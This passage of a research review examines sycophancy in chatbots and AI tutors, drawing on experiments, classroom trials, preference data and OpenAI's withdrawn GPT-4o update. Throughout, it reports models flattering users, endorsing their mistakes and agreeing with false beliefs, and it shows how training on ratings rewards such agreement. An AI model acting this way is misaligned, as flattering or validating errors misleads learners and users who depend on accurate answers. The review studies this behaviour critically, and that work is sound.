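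Dropouts could have distorted the comparison, because 16% of the random-number group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting examples. But counting the dropouts as failures would lower the random-number group's discovery rate only to about 25%. More than two-thirds of that group still failed, even though their confidence had dropped sharply. They had learned that their guess was wrong, but not what was right. A student in that position would need an explanation as well as surprising examples.

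### Agreement that comes with information

An agreeable chatbot can still improve people's decisions if it also tells them something useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

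The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the figure was 77%. To measure the effect on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had started on opposite sides:

Gap = average choice of people leaning towards a higher amount − average choice of people leaning towards a lower one

The gap between people shrank from 1.03 standard deviations without AI to 0.81 with the ordinary chatbot. With the more sycophantic chatbot it was about 1.00, not significantly different from having no AI. More agreement therefore cancelled most of the narrowing but did not drive people further apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected agreement to widen the gap by pushing people further in the direction they already favoured.

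A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since people who were leaning the right way can also change their minds. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The more sycophantic version gave the correct answer less often and mentioned fewer facts.

This helps explain why the results differ from those of the number puzzle. In the puzzle, the sequences were almost the only evidence, so choosing them to fit a guess removed the evidence the user needed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, even an agreeable chatbot raised some opposing points and supplied facts. The gap narrowed more in conversations with more of both, although this is only a correlation.

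Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount what they say. Seeing 8-10-12 shouldn't make a user more confident if they know it was chosen to fit a guess. In line with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. The machine-learning students showed a similar pattern. Neither study assigned people to use AI more or less often, so frequent users may differ in other ways.

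Another experiment found no effect on the quality of users' work. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people write two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate test where a simulated user kept defending wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first finished with 82% of its answers right, the ordinary version with 60% and the most sycophantic with 9%.

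Yet the final emails were about equally good. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the average scores for the other three versions were within 0.05 points of the ordinary version's on a five-point scale, with margins of error of about 0.16. That rules out a large effect on the quality of these emails, at least as graded by an AI model. But most adults can write a complaint without specialist knowledge, so the chatbot may have had few serious mistakes to correct. Failing to correct a student's misconception about overfitting could do more harm.

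### Teaching people to ask differently

If stating a belief invites agreement, users might get better advice by leaving it out. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* tested whether training people in techniques like this helps. Its 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by usefulness in imagined survival situations. They made a list alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice afterwards.

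All 60 participants watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned general techniques for writing clear prompts, while the other 32 learned to watch for agreement, keep their assumptions out of the prompt, and ask for criticism and evidence.

Compared with the change in the other group, the specialised training cut the odds that GPT-4o would put a user's wrong item in the same position to about a quarter. But GPT-4o still included just as many of the user's wrong items in its advice, and the final lists were no more accurate.

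Both groups had seen the warning, so the experiment can't show whether a warning is better than none. It also doesn't show how many people used the techniques they learned. The training may be ineffective, or people may not have followed it.

The study gives weaker evidence about harm, because it did not vary how agreeable GPT-4o was. The more often GPT-4o repeated a person's wrong items, the less accurate that person's final list tended to be. The repetition may have misled people, but those who defended their wrong choices more firmly might also have drawn more agreement and changed their choices less. The researchers also suggest that a model may reuse items because they are already in the conversation. In that case, telling it to be less agreeable might not be enough.

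### Whether people notice

The 24 machine-learning students used both chatbots and then said whether they had noticed any difference. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed none. Comparing two chatbots should make sycophancy easier to see than in ordinary use, yet 17 students missed it, though they had only about 15 minutes with each.

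The students did not rate the chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness, reliability or enjoyability. However, they rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their program had improved more with it. Some seem to have sensed that one session went better but not known why. One student blamed the poor results with the agreeable chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

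Naveed and Fain found a similar lack of sensitivity in a separate study, where 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four chatbot versions. Ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the two more sycophantic ones. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful, so they responded more to disagreement than to extra agreement. But these topics were matters of opinion, so a chatbot could agree without making a factual error that a user might catch.

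Some users detect sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from ChatGPT users who noticed excessive praise, checked answers against books or other models, or asked again while pretending to be someone else. The comments don't show how many users detect it.

These methods also miss some cases. A model can agree without praising, and checking helps only if the user suspects a problem or knows the subject. One of the machine-learning students said that wrong information is easy to spot in a familiar field but had been impossible to spot in the experiment. In the number puzzle, checking the sequences would have revealed no error, because they all followed the true rule.

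### After the conversation ends

These experiments show that a chatbot instructed to agree can leave people surer of their mistakes, and that novices can do worse work with it than with one that corrects them. The experiments all measured people during a session or soon after it, so they don't show whether the mistakes last.

Corbett and Tangen (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*. For two months, they followed 375 people who believed myths about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group had a short conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the myth. Another read a textbook passage arguing against it, and a third chatted with the model about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

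The corrective conversation reduced belief in the myth more than the passage did, immediately and ten days later. After two months the two were about equally effective, and both groups still believed the myth less than those who had chatted about something else. A learner who misses a correction can therefore believe a myth more strongly for at least two months than one who receives it. But the unrelated chat didn't endorse the myth, so the experiment can't show whether agreeing with a myth does more lasting harm than saying nothing about it.

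A chatbot that leaves a student's misconception uncorrected does lasting harm only if the misconception also persists through lessons, homework and conversations with classmates. Testing this would require randomly assigning students to a more or less agreeable tutor, then giving them a later exam without AI. Similarly, flawed code that a coding assistant fails to correct does lasting harm only if tests and reviewers also miss the flaw. No experiment seems to have varied how readily a coding assistant agrees with professional programmers and then counted the bugs that reached a finished product.

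## What trials of AI tutors show about learning

Some trials of AI tutors have lasted a semester or longer, unlike the experiments on agreement. But most compared students who had an AI tutor with students who did not, or compared two tutor designs, so they give only indirect evidence about what a student loses when a tutor leaves a mistake uncorrected.

### Practice scores, learning and the feeling of learning

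A trial can measure how well students do with the tool, how well they do later without it, or how much they feel they have learned. Hypothetical results for two classes practising fractions illustrate how much these measures can differ.

| Class | Practice score | Test a week later, without AI | "How much did you learn?" (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chatbot | 90% | 55% | 8 |
| Without | 65% | 65% | 6 |

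The students with the chatbot did better during practice and felt they had learned more. But if both classes started at the same level, as random assignment is meant to ensure, the later test of what students could do on their own shows that the chatbot students learned less. A chatbot can raise practice scores by supplying answers, and a fluent explanation can make a method feel familiar to someone who still can't use it.

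A study at UMass Amherst compared two sections of an economics course. The 29 students in one section could use AI tools with guidance, while the 28 in the other were not allowed to use them. The students with AI were more engaged and more confident, but their exam scores were no better. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on exam scores.

Better work isn't proof of learning either, because feedback that improves one essay may not improve the student's next one. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a trial with 354 economics students who revised essays after feedback from teaching assistants. The feedback that drew on an AI system's suggestions led to better revisions. The teaching assistants corrected 12% of the system's judgements before students saw them.

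Researchers usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of students score within one standard deviation of the average. The size of an effect is then:

Effect size = (average with the tutor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation on the fractions test is 20 points, the chatbot's effect is (55 − 65) ÷ 20 = −0.5 standard deviations. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 31st. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites average gains of about 0.3 standard deviations from human tutoring and 0.05 to 0.20 from maths practice software. An effect as small as 0.1 is therefore ordinary for software that schools already use.

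Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review published in November, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3%, could test cause and effect. The March edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found only 20. In those 20, students did better at maths practice, programming projects and writing while they had an AI tool, but results without it were mixed.

### A chatbot that gives answers

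The best-known example of this pattern is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with an unrestricted version of GPT-4. Another used a version that gave hints instead of answers and whose instructions included teachers' hints and common student errors. A third had no AI.

Students who practised with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. When the students then took a test without help, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as the group without AI.

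The usual explanation is that students copied answers instead of working them out, as Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) reported when the results came out. But the unrestricted chatbot was also wrong about half the time, using a faulty method on 42% of the practice problems and making arithmetic errors on 8%. The hint-giving tutor had the correct solutions, so it made fewer of these errors.

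The two tutors therefore differed both in how much work they left to the student and in how often they were right, so comparing them can't show how much of the damage came from copying and how much from wrong explanations. Current models make far fewer errors in school maths, so wrong explanations would probably matter less today, but students can still copy correct answers.

It is also unclear why the hint-giving tutor raised practice scores so much without improving test results. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

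### When students hardly use the tutor

The University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant before offering it to the whole campus. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. It included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn 2025 semester. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that each instructor selected. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to add the assistant to their classes.

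Where both groups taught the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90. These effects are large enough that the average student would fall to about the 36th percentile for grades and the 18th for participation.

Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also includes the result for grades across all the courses. They fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

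Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the results are hard to believe because so few students used the assistant. Only about 15% of those with access ever tried it, and about 40% of these had a single session. If the assistant had affected only the students who used it, an average fall of 0.29 across everyone with access would require a far larger fall among users:

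0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

That would drop an average student to about the 3rd percentile. A few sessions with a chatbot seem unlikely to do so much damage.

Access could still have affected students who never opened the assistant. They had other AI tools, and being offered an official one may have made them feel freer to use the others. Instructors may also have changed how they taught. But chance is a serious possibility, because the researchers randomised only 30 instructors, each of whom influenced the grades and online activities of whole classes. A few strict graders in one group could shift the result, although comparing sections of the same course reduces this risk.

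Final grades are also an imperfect measure of learning, because they often include homework that students can do with AI. Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found that top grades had become more common since 2022, especially where homework counted for more. AI doing some of the work explains this pattern better than a general improvement in learning does.

Even if the Maryland result is right, we can learn very little from it about correction. Only 0.7% of students' requests asked for feedback on their own work, so the assistant rarely had an attempt to correct. About 74% asked for information, explanations or solutions. Bartanen also points out that only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the wider launch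 remains on hold and that the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings.

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied an AI maths tutor called Goblins, with more hopeful results. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona used it over a school year. Teachers assigned the problems, and the tutor helped students step by step through text, speech and a shared whiteboard. About half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

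The students who used Goblins more may have been keener on maths, so the study can't show that the tutor caused the difference. Many students in Arizona used the tutor, but they weren't chosen at random. At Maryland, access to the assistant was assigned at random, but few students used it, so the two results don't really conflict.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year randomised trial with regular practice in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Some grade levels used Khan Academy, a practice website, while others had their usual remedial maths. Khan Academy came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Assignment to the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research.

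Khanmigo may have added so little because students made little use of it. Message records from the second year show that nearly every student tried it, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that waits for students to ask will leave most mistakes undiscussed, however good its corrections are. Khan Academy later redesigned the tutor to start by itself during practice.

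### Help that starts with a mistake

In other trials, the software offered help whenever a student got a question wrong. One was the UK classroom trial of LearnLM mentioned earlier, in which human tutors checked the AI's messages. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 on the maths platform Eedi. After a wrong answer, the student was randomly assigned to chat with a human tutor, chat with LearnLM or receive a pre-written hint.

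The human tutors could edit each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it. According to FutureEd, they approved 76.4% with little or no editing. They changed the other 23.6% more substantially or replaced them. Only 0.14% of the messages contained a factual error, so the tutors must have made nearly all of these larger changes for other reasons, such as to teach the point differently.

Eedi's *AI in education 7* reports that more than 90% of students got the original question right on a second try after chatting with either LearnLM or a human tutor. The success rate was lower after a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, students who had chatted with LearnLM were right about 66% of the time, compared with 61% for those who had chatted with a human. The trial was small, so this difference is uncertain. Both questions also came soon after the help, so the trial doesn't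 show what students remembered weeks later.

The comparison also favoured LearnLM, because its messages had a human editor and the human tutors' messages did not. Students never saw the errors that the editors caught, so the trial can't show what those errors would have done. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* estimates how many errors a student would meet without an editor, assuming 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks a year:

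50 × 5 × 35 × 0.14% ≈ 12 errors a year

This doesn't include any student mistakes that the tutor passed over.

Oreopoulos and colleagues came closest to testing correction itself. More than 6,000 Tennessee middle-school students spent a class period practising on a website called NUMI. Every student who gave a wrong answer learned that it was wrong. The website then showed some students a worked solution, while an AI tutor took others through the problem in steps and asked them questions. The researchers also required some students, chosen at random, to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

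After a mistake, students with the AI tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right, but they took longer. A week later, all the students took a short test without help. Among those who had needed three correct answers in a row before moving on, the AI group scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question matching the first exercise they had practised, though this gain was only marginally significant. They did no better on a similar question about a topic they hadn't practised, which is consistent with the gain coming from practice. The AI tutor had almost no effect on students who could move on freely.

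The same trial shows that success in practice can be misleading. Among students without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who reached that streak by 28.7 percentage points but didn't improve their scores a week later.

The 3-point gain probably understates the value of correction, because the students without AI also saw that they were wrong and could read the right method. The trial measured what a guided explanation adds to that correction, so a tutor that said nothing about the mistake, or praised it, could have done much worse than either version.

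### Learning to program

Studies of learning to program have similar problems. William & Mary's *The art of asking questions* (2024) describes a study of an introductory course in which students with an AI assistant improved more on the final exam than students without it. Lyu, one of the researchers, doubted that this result settled whether the students had learned the material.

How much students learn seems to depend on how they use the assistant. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite research by Lehmann and colleagues on coding classes, in which students who asked an AI model for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions did not. This is a correlation, and students who ask for explanations may be more motivated to begin with. Because of this pattern, some programming tutors withhold complete solutions, but Oreopoulos and colleagues note that researchers have mostly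 judged these tutors by how students use and rate them, not by randomised tests of later skill.

None of these studies varied whether the assistant pointed out bugs in a student's own code. Pointing out bugs could have a smaller effect than correcting mistakes in maths, because running the code exposes some bugs, but a beginner who doesn't notice a bug may repeat it in the next program. A good test of what such students had learned would include finding bugs without AI as well as writing new code.

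### The trial that would isolate correction

Most of these trials varied access to a tutor or the tutor's design, and none deliberately varied whether the tutor corrected students' mistakes. Students with a tutor may learn less because they copy answers, skip other coursework or receive wrong explanations, or they may learn more because they practise more. The trials therefore don't measure how much an uncorrected mistake harms learning.

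The more successful tutors also had safeguards against the failures described here. In a Harvard physics trial, students tested straight afterwards had learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a good class. But Potkalitsky explains in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that the tutor had the correct solutions in advance and released its help one step at a time. LearnLM had human editors, and NUMI marked every answer. These tutors' results may not carry over to a general chatbot that has to find the mistake itself.

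The debugging experiment described earlier did vary how readily a chatbot agreed, but it measured students only around the session. A trial of lasting effects could give every student the same lesson, problems and tutor. The tutor would have an answer key and a list of common misconceptions, so that it could recognise the mistakes under study. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. The student's randomly assigned group would determine the reply:

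- Correction: "You've added the tops and the bottoms. Try writing both fractions in sixths first."
- No comment: "Thanks. Here's the next problem."
- Endorsement: "That's right, well done. Here's the next problem."

Students would take a test without AI a week later and again at the end of the term, with new fraction problems that someone with the same misconception would get wrong. Comparing the first and second groups would measure the benefit of correction, and comparing the second and third would measure the extra harm of endorsing a mistake. Adding a fourth group, whose tutor sometimes rejected correct answers, would measure the harm of those rejections. The researchers should also ask students how much they thought they had learned, to see whether those whose mistakes were endorsed noticed any loss.

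Assigning students to each group would be better than assigning single mistakes, because an explanation of one fraction problem can help with the next. The groups would also need equal practice time. Otherwise, the corrected students might learn more only because they spent longer on each problem, or they might finish fewer problems, as the students with NUMI's tutor did.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

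2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² students

Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 175 students per group, but detecting an effect of 0.1 requires nearly 1,600. NUMI's trial shows that a school district can supply this many students for a single lesson.

The harder problem is ethical, because the researchers would be leaving children with mistakes on purpose, and the longer they waited to give the last test, the longer the children would keep those mistakes. They could limit the trial to a small topic, get parents' consent and correct everyone at the end. They could also teach an invented system of symbols, where a lasting mistake would do no harm. But students would never see those symbols in another lesson, so the trial couldn't show how often ordinary schooling corrects a mistake that a tutor has left uncorrected.

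## User satisfaction, training and the cost of correcting

Developers can't run a term-long trial for every new model, so they rely on quicker measures, including how much users like its answers. Some researchers argue that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree when developers use those ratings to train them and decide which ones to release. If they are right, a company that closely follows its users' ratings could end up with a tutor that corrects them less.

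### Whether people prefer agreement

Some early evidence comes from data that Anthropic used in training Claude 2, in which people chose between pairs of answers. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

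The more recent analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a small average preference for agreement and includes a sample from the same collection (HH-RLHF). The table compares the answer people chose with the alternative.

| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
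| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was stronger in conversations where the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Those users are probably the most likely to defend a mistake.

People may also choose an agreeable answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues wrote three kinds of reply to 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception. Crowd-workers usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their errors show how easily a persuasive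 falsehood can mislead a rater, not how much people enjoy hearing they are right.

The preference model used to train Claude 2, which predicted which answers people would like, scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with bare corrections favored the agreeing replies, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using a similar preference model. Still, a tutor that explains its corrections should lose much less in ratings than one that only says "wrong".

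The clearest evidence that people reward agreement comes from studies of personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

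Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments the paper compares on these measures, they trusted the agreeing AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Agreement also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

These experiments didn't involve schoolwork or code, where a wrong answer can lose the user marks or break a program. They also compared agreement with outright disapproval. In the live conversations, the disagreeing chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A tutor who points out a sign error makes a much milder criticism. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, because people often took neutral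 replies as approval.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarises experiments by Rathje and colleagues that found a similar pattern in political conversations. People enjoyed talking to a chatbot more when it validated their views, although this made their views more extreme and made them more certain of those views.

### What students and programmers reward

The students in the debugging experiment described earlier didn't rate the agreeable and corrective chatbots significantly differently. Agreement may matter less when people want a working program, or the students may have had too little time to judge. With only 24 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

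In real programming courses, students seem to value feedback that helps them finish. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines two GPT-4 tutors in an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. The tutors commented whenever a student's code failed a test, and students could rate each comment. Their ratings were more closely associated with whether they acted on the feedback, and did so correctly, than with its teaching quality.

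Part of that association comes from the rating scale. The top rating was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed", so students were partly reporting whether their program worked. The tutor also had little opportunity to flatter students in this course, because they already knew that their code had failed. In this setting, ratings could reward a tutor for correcting errors, but also for giving the answer away.

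Some students want direct help. In *ClassAid* (2026), a study of an AI system for programming classes, 42.6% of students preferred technical feedback, which gave specific code suggestions and fixes. Another 14.8% preferred a less direct mode, and the rest chose a mode that adapted automatically. Some students worried that technical feedback would make them rely too much on the AI.

In *Feedback That Clicks* (2025), physics students ranked feedback generated from their own prompt and from two more carefully structured prompts, one of which included principles of effective feedback. Most ranked the feedback from their own prompt last. So students can recognise and prefer better feedback than they would have asked for, but the study did not test whether they prefer correction to agreement.

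In the open-source projects that Farrag cites, developers rejected most comments from AI reviewers. A reviewer trained on which comments developers accept would probably learn to make fewer needless objections, but it could also learn to withhold correct warnings that developers tend to dismiss. The company training it could tell these effects apart only by checking the rejected comments for real bugs.

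### From ratings to a released model

A preference for agreement affects a model only if training gives it enough weight. Developers usually combine several scores, and a simplified version with two of them shows when ratings can outweigh accuracy:

Total score = (1 − w) × accuracy score + w × user rating

Here w is the weight given to the user's rating. Suppose users rate a correction 0.6 and an agreeing answer 1. If the accuracy check works perfectly, it scores the correction 1 and the agreeing answer 0, and the agreeing answer gets the higher total only if w is above about 71%. But if the check barely penalizes the mistake, scoring the correction 0.9 and the agreeing answer 0.8, the agreeing answer gets the higher total whenever w is above 20%. Even a modest weight on ratings can therefore favor the agreeing answer when the mistake is hard to detect, such as a subtle flaw in a proof.

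The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in late April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

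The update looked good in tests and user trials. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

This supports the argument's claim about release decisions better than its claim about training. OpenAI didn't report testing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal separately, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say in it whether the updated model was worse at correcting schoolwork or code.

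Sharma and colleagues found that as Claude 2 was trained against a preference model, it became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. Some sycophancy was already present before this training, so the training can't have been the only cause. When the researchers instead used the same preference model to choose the best of several answers from an earlier model, repetition of users' mistakes fell.

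Developers can also make a model agree with users more often without collecting any user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They used rubrics for 20 values to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average when the rubrics favoured these values and 36.9% when they favoured the opposite.

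The difference was small, and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. But the social harmony rubric shows how a developer who asks only for a pleasant tutor could accidentally penalise correction.

### The case for gentleness

Users may have good reasons to dislike correction. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 estimates of how feedback affects performance. Feedback helped on average, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but more than a third of the estimates were negative. If a tutor corrects every mistake, some of those corrections may not help.

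A discouraged student may also stop using the tutor. Suppose 100 students would each make 20 mistakes over a term. A blunt tutor corrects 95% of the mistakes it sees, but 25 students give up on it at the start. A gentle tutor lets more mistakes pass, correcting only 80%, but loses just five students. The gentle tutor makes more corrections overall:

- Blunt tutor: 75 × 20 × 95% = 1,425
- Gentle tutor: 95 × 20 × 80% = 1,520

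These numbers are invented, but some students do value a tutor that doesn't make them feel judged. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) surveyed cybersecurity students who had used an AI tutor. Most of those who compared it with human teaching assistants thought it was worse at clearing up confusion and explaining concepts. But in written comments, eight students said the AI tutor was easier to approach, and one mentioned not feeling judged. A student who would never show a weak attempt to a person might show it to a chatbot, which then has a chance to correct it.

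Deferring to a teacher can also be right. Courses differ on whether zero is a natural number. If a student's notes start the natural numbers at one, a tutor that corrects this to zero will confuse the student and may lose them marks. Similarly, a coding assistant should usually follow a team's conventions even if it would normally recommend something else.

Kasneci and Kasneci reply that a tutor can be "kind-but-correct", since neither tact nor respect for a course's conventions requires it to accept a misconception. In the invented example, a tutor as accurate as the blunt one and as welcoming as the gentle one would make 95 × 20 × 95% = 1,805 corrections, more than either of them.

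Kluger and DeNisi's results fit this reply fairly well. Feedback tended to be less effective when it discouraged people or threatened their self-esteem, but also when it praised them, and more effective when it included the correct solution. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the person instead of the task. On that account, "The minus sign applies to both terms" should work better than either "You always mix these up" or "You're brilliant." But the studies they combined were done long before AI tutors, so they can't show how students react to correction from a chatbot.

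### Whether a model can be warm and still correct people

In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues wrote both agreeing and disagreeing replies in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like one. The style didn't significantly change how right people felt they were, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how they rated the quality of the replies. Developers may therefore not be able to make disagreement as popular as agreement just by softening the wording.

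In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a standard maths test, so a developer who checked only such tests could miss the problem.

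Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the loss of accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations. One version of the set kept ChatGPT's original answers, and training on it often did as much damage as training on warm answers, or more. On a test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the original answers or the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame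 the mismatch between the chat conversations and the test questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote both the warm and the cold answers, while Shi and colleagues used ChatGPT's original answers as the control for their rewritten warm ones. If rewriting also improved the answers, it could have hidden some of the harm from warmth in Shi and colleagues' study. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold answers were also more concise, so their study doesn't fully isolate warmth either.

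Shi and colleagues' next experiment suggests that using warmth everywhere does have a downside. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the test questions. One version was always warm, while the other was warm for emotional support, direct for maths, professional for medicine and firm when users pressed for agreement. The table shows scores on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

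| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models became less honest when trained to be warm all the time, and did better when trained to match their tone to the task. The second kind of training also gave them practice in standing firm, so tone may not explain the whole difference. In a separate sycophancy test, this training raised the share of questions on which Llama resisted the user's view only from about 4% to 10%, so it didn't solve the wider problem.

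Prompts can partly separate warmth from inaccuracy. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts gave the best accuracy of the eight prompts they tried. A tutor could likewise reassure a student who is stuck and state plainly which step is wrong.

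Keeping models both accurate and warm may still take some effort. For example, Pulipaka and colleagues found that an instruction to put accuracy first made most of the models they tested colder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually resisted emotional appeals in EduFrameTrap, but that benchmark didn't measure whether students would have found the replies kind.

### What developers do about it

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add pre-release tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight than short-term reactions. That could help programmers, who may become dissatisfied when a bug appears later, but it would help students less if they never learn that an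 answer was wrong.

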